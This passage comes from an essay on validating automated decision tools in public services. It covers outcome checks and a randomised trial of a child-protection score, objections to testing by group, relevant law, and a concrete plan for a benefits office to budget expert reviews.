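The same audit would include only four claims a year from a group that makes up 0.2% of claimants. It would also miss any mistake that the auditors share with the model.

### Outcomes and trials

Outcome validation, which compares decisions with what happened later, can reveal errors that experts share, provided the outcome doesn't depend on the same experts. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) compared scores from a child-protection tool in a large Colorado county with hospital records that the developers never had. Like Allegheny County's tool, it predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home. Children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of kinds linked to maltreatment, and the pattern was similar across the main racial, gender and income groups.

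This is better evidence than removals alone, since hospitals don't decide which children to remove. But not every injured child reaches a hospital, and an investigation may prevent an injury. A benefits office might validate outcomes by finding out what happened to a random sample of the people it refused. That takes time and staff, and the selective labels problem remains wherever a refusal prevents the outcome from occurring.

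Even an accurate score may not improve decisions, so Grimon and Mills also ran a randomised trial, which covered 4,681 children over 17 months. The county randomly chose the households for which its teams could see the score. The teams investigated about the same share of children with the tool as without it, but seem to have chosen them better. An index of six kinds of hospital visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Injury-related visits fell by 21%, though this result was less certain (p = 0.068).

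The trial provides much weaker evidence about Black children, because it included only 170 of them. Without the tool, their harm index was 0.38 standard deviations higher than other children's. The tool's estimated extra benefit for them was 0.23, which would remove about 60% of the gap. But the standard error was 0.38 (p = 0.546), so the 95% interval runs from an extra benefit of 0.97, which would more than eliminate the gap, to an extra harm of 0.51, which would more than double it. The county's records also lacked a race for 29% of the children.

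Grimon and Mills say in their abstract that the tool reduced harm "especially among disadvantaged groups", which overstates this evidence. In the body of the paper, they state that the reductions in disparities are not statistically significant. They also disclose that a highly significant joint result in earlier versions came from a software error.

If the true extra benefit were 0.23, a trial would need roughly 3,600 Black children to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Given their share of this county's reports, the trial would have to enroll about 100,000 children in all. Most institutions could never run a trial that large, though several counties with larger Black populations might manage one together.

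Randomised trials are the only practice described here that directly measures whether people make better decisions with the tool than without it, but they are slow and expensive. *AI as an intervention* suggests using silent trials and existing data first, so that only the more promising models reach a randomised trial.

### Objections to testing by group

Some institutions can't lawfully record people's ethnicity or disability, and others have good reason not to. A list of disabled claimants could leak, or a later government could use it against them. But many of the groups that matter can be identified from less sensitive data. The benefits office already records irregular income and temporary accommodation to decide claims. Paired tests require no data about real claimants' groups. For sensitive features, an independent body could survey a sample of volunteers and give the office only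 the totals. Volunteers may differ from everyone else, so this is only a partial answer. Without it, however, an office could be left in the position of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which could fully measure the risk of discrimination only by age.

A second objection is that gaps between groups can mislead when base rates differ. In the next table, an invented model makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in two groups, but far more people in the first group are not entitled to support.

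| | Regular income | Irregular income |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| People not entitled | 400 | 100 |
| Of those, refused | 360 (90%) | 90 (90%) |
| People entitled | 1,600 | 1,900 |
| Of those, refused | 80 (5%) | 95 (5%) |
| Share of refusals that are correct | 82% | 49% |

An entitled claimant has the same 5% risk of being wrongly refused in either group, although the last row alone makes the model look much worse for people with irregular incomes. The office should therefore report error rates separately for entitled and unentitled people, along with the share of refusals that are correct. The last row is still useful because it shows that half of the refusals in the second group are wrong, so a caseworker who rechecks them will correct many mistakes.

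The hardest objection to answer is that small institutions lack the resources for these practices. A rural hospital may see three patients a year from a rare group. But 50 such hospitals see 150, and they could pool their cases in a shared test set that one panel of experts labels once. Walia and colleagues built something similar from police reports that no single county could have collected. An independent body would have to hold the test set and keep it secret, because a supplier who saw the cases could tune its model to them. A shared set won't reveal a problem that comes from one hospital's scanner, so each hospital would still need a small local test.

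Outside auditors can also spread the cost of testing. Walia and colleagues point to audits that found commercial face recognition worked much worse for darker-skinned women, and commercial speech recognition much worse for Black speakers. Later work suggests that publicizing these results pushed suppliers to improve their products, which would benefit every customer, including those who never paid for a test. An institution that can't afford to run a test or get access to someone else's can still delegate less to its model.

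### What the law requires

California's justice department advises prosecutors to check redaction software on "a representative set of documents" and to monitor it over time. Walia and colleagues criticise this guidance because it limits validation to whether the software performs adequately.

British public bodies have a duty under the Equality Act 2010 to consider how their decisions affect people with protected characteristics, such as race, sex and disability. In 2020, in a case brought by Edward Bridges, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court did not accept the supplier's commercial secrecy as an excuse, which matters for any public body that buys an opaque system.

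The European Union's AI Act goes further for high-risk systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide eligibility for benefits. Suppliers will have to use suitably representative test data, check for bias and, where appropriate, tell users how the system performs for specific groups. The Act also allows them to process sensitive personal data to detect bias, under strict conditions. As of October 2026, the duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

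New York City requires an independent auditor to compare how often an automated hiring tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. But the auditor may leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data, and doesn't have to check whether the selections were correct.

None of these rules sets a minimum number of cases for each group, so an institution can comply with all of them and still know very little about its smallest groups. The British and New York rules also cover only listed characteristics, so they wouldn't require anyone to check the results for seasonal workers.

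### A plan for the benefits office

Suppose the office can pay for 3,000 expert reviews, as many as there were claims in its original test. It first lists five groups whose circumstances make claims hard to decide and writes down what it will do if the model performs poorly on any of them. It then runs paired tests, which use almost none of the reviews. If the model grants claims because of a charity's letterhead, removing the letterhead will reveal this.

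The office then runs the model silently for three months while caseworkers decide every claim. It spends the reviews like this:

| Claims to review | Reviews | What the office can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Random claims from the silent run | 800 | Overall agreement to within about 1.5 points |
| 200 from each of the five named groups | 1,000 | Whether agreement in a group is nearer 95% or 90% |
| 60 from each of five groups that slice discovery suggests | 300 | Whether a suspected failure is real and large |
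| Refusals on which the model and the caseworker agreed | 300 | Whether they share a mistake |
| Random claims during the first year of use | 600 | Whether anything has changed since launch |

The reviewers see neither the model's answer nor the caseworker's. Appeal judges review the 300 cases that both the model and the caseworker refused, because the office needs reviewers who did not learn the rules from its staff. At 20 minutes each, 3,000 reviews take 1,000 hours, about 3% of the hours the model saves in a year, though the judges will cost more.

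For each named group, the office relies on the model only if the reviewers disagree with it on at most 12 of the 200 claims. A group with 90% agreement would pass about 3% of the time, and a group with 95% agreement about 80% of the time. Agreement is only 60% for claimants in temporary accommodation, which would mean about 80 disagreements, so caseworkers would keep deciding this group's 2,000 claims a year. That would give up another 2% of the saving.

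The judges would find the mistake about self-employed claimants. If caseworkers refuse 10% of all claims, they refuse 300 in every 3,000, and 80 of those refusals are wrongful. A model that copies the caseworkers would repeat this mistake, so about 80 of the 300 refusals that the judges read would be wrong. The office would then have to correct its own practice as well as the model.

The plan could still miss a group that makes up 0.2% of claimants if nobody thinks to name it and slice discovery doesn't find it. The 1,400 random reviews would include only about three of its claims. The group's best protection is a refusal letter that explains how to ask a caseworker to decide the claim again, and one person at the office who reads every successful request and looks for what the claimants have in common.
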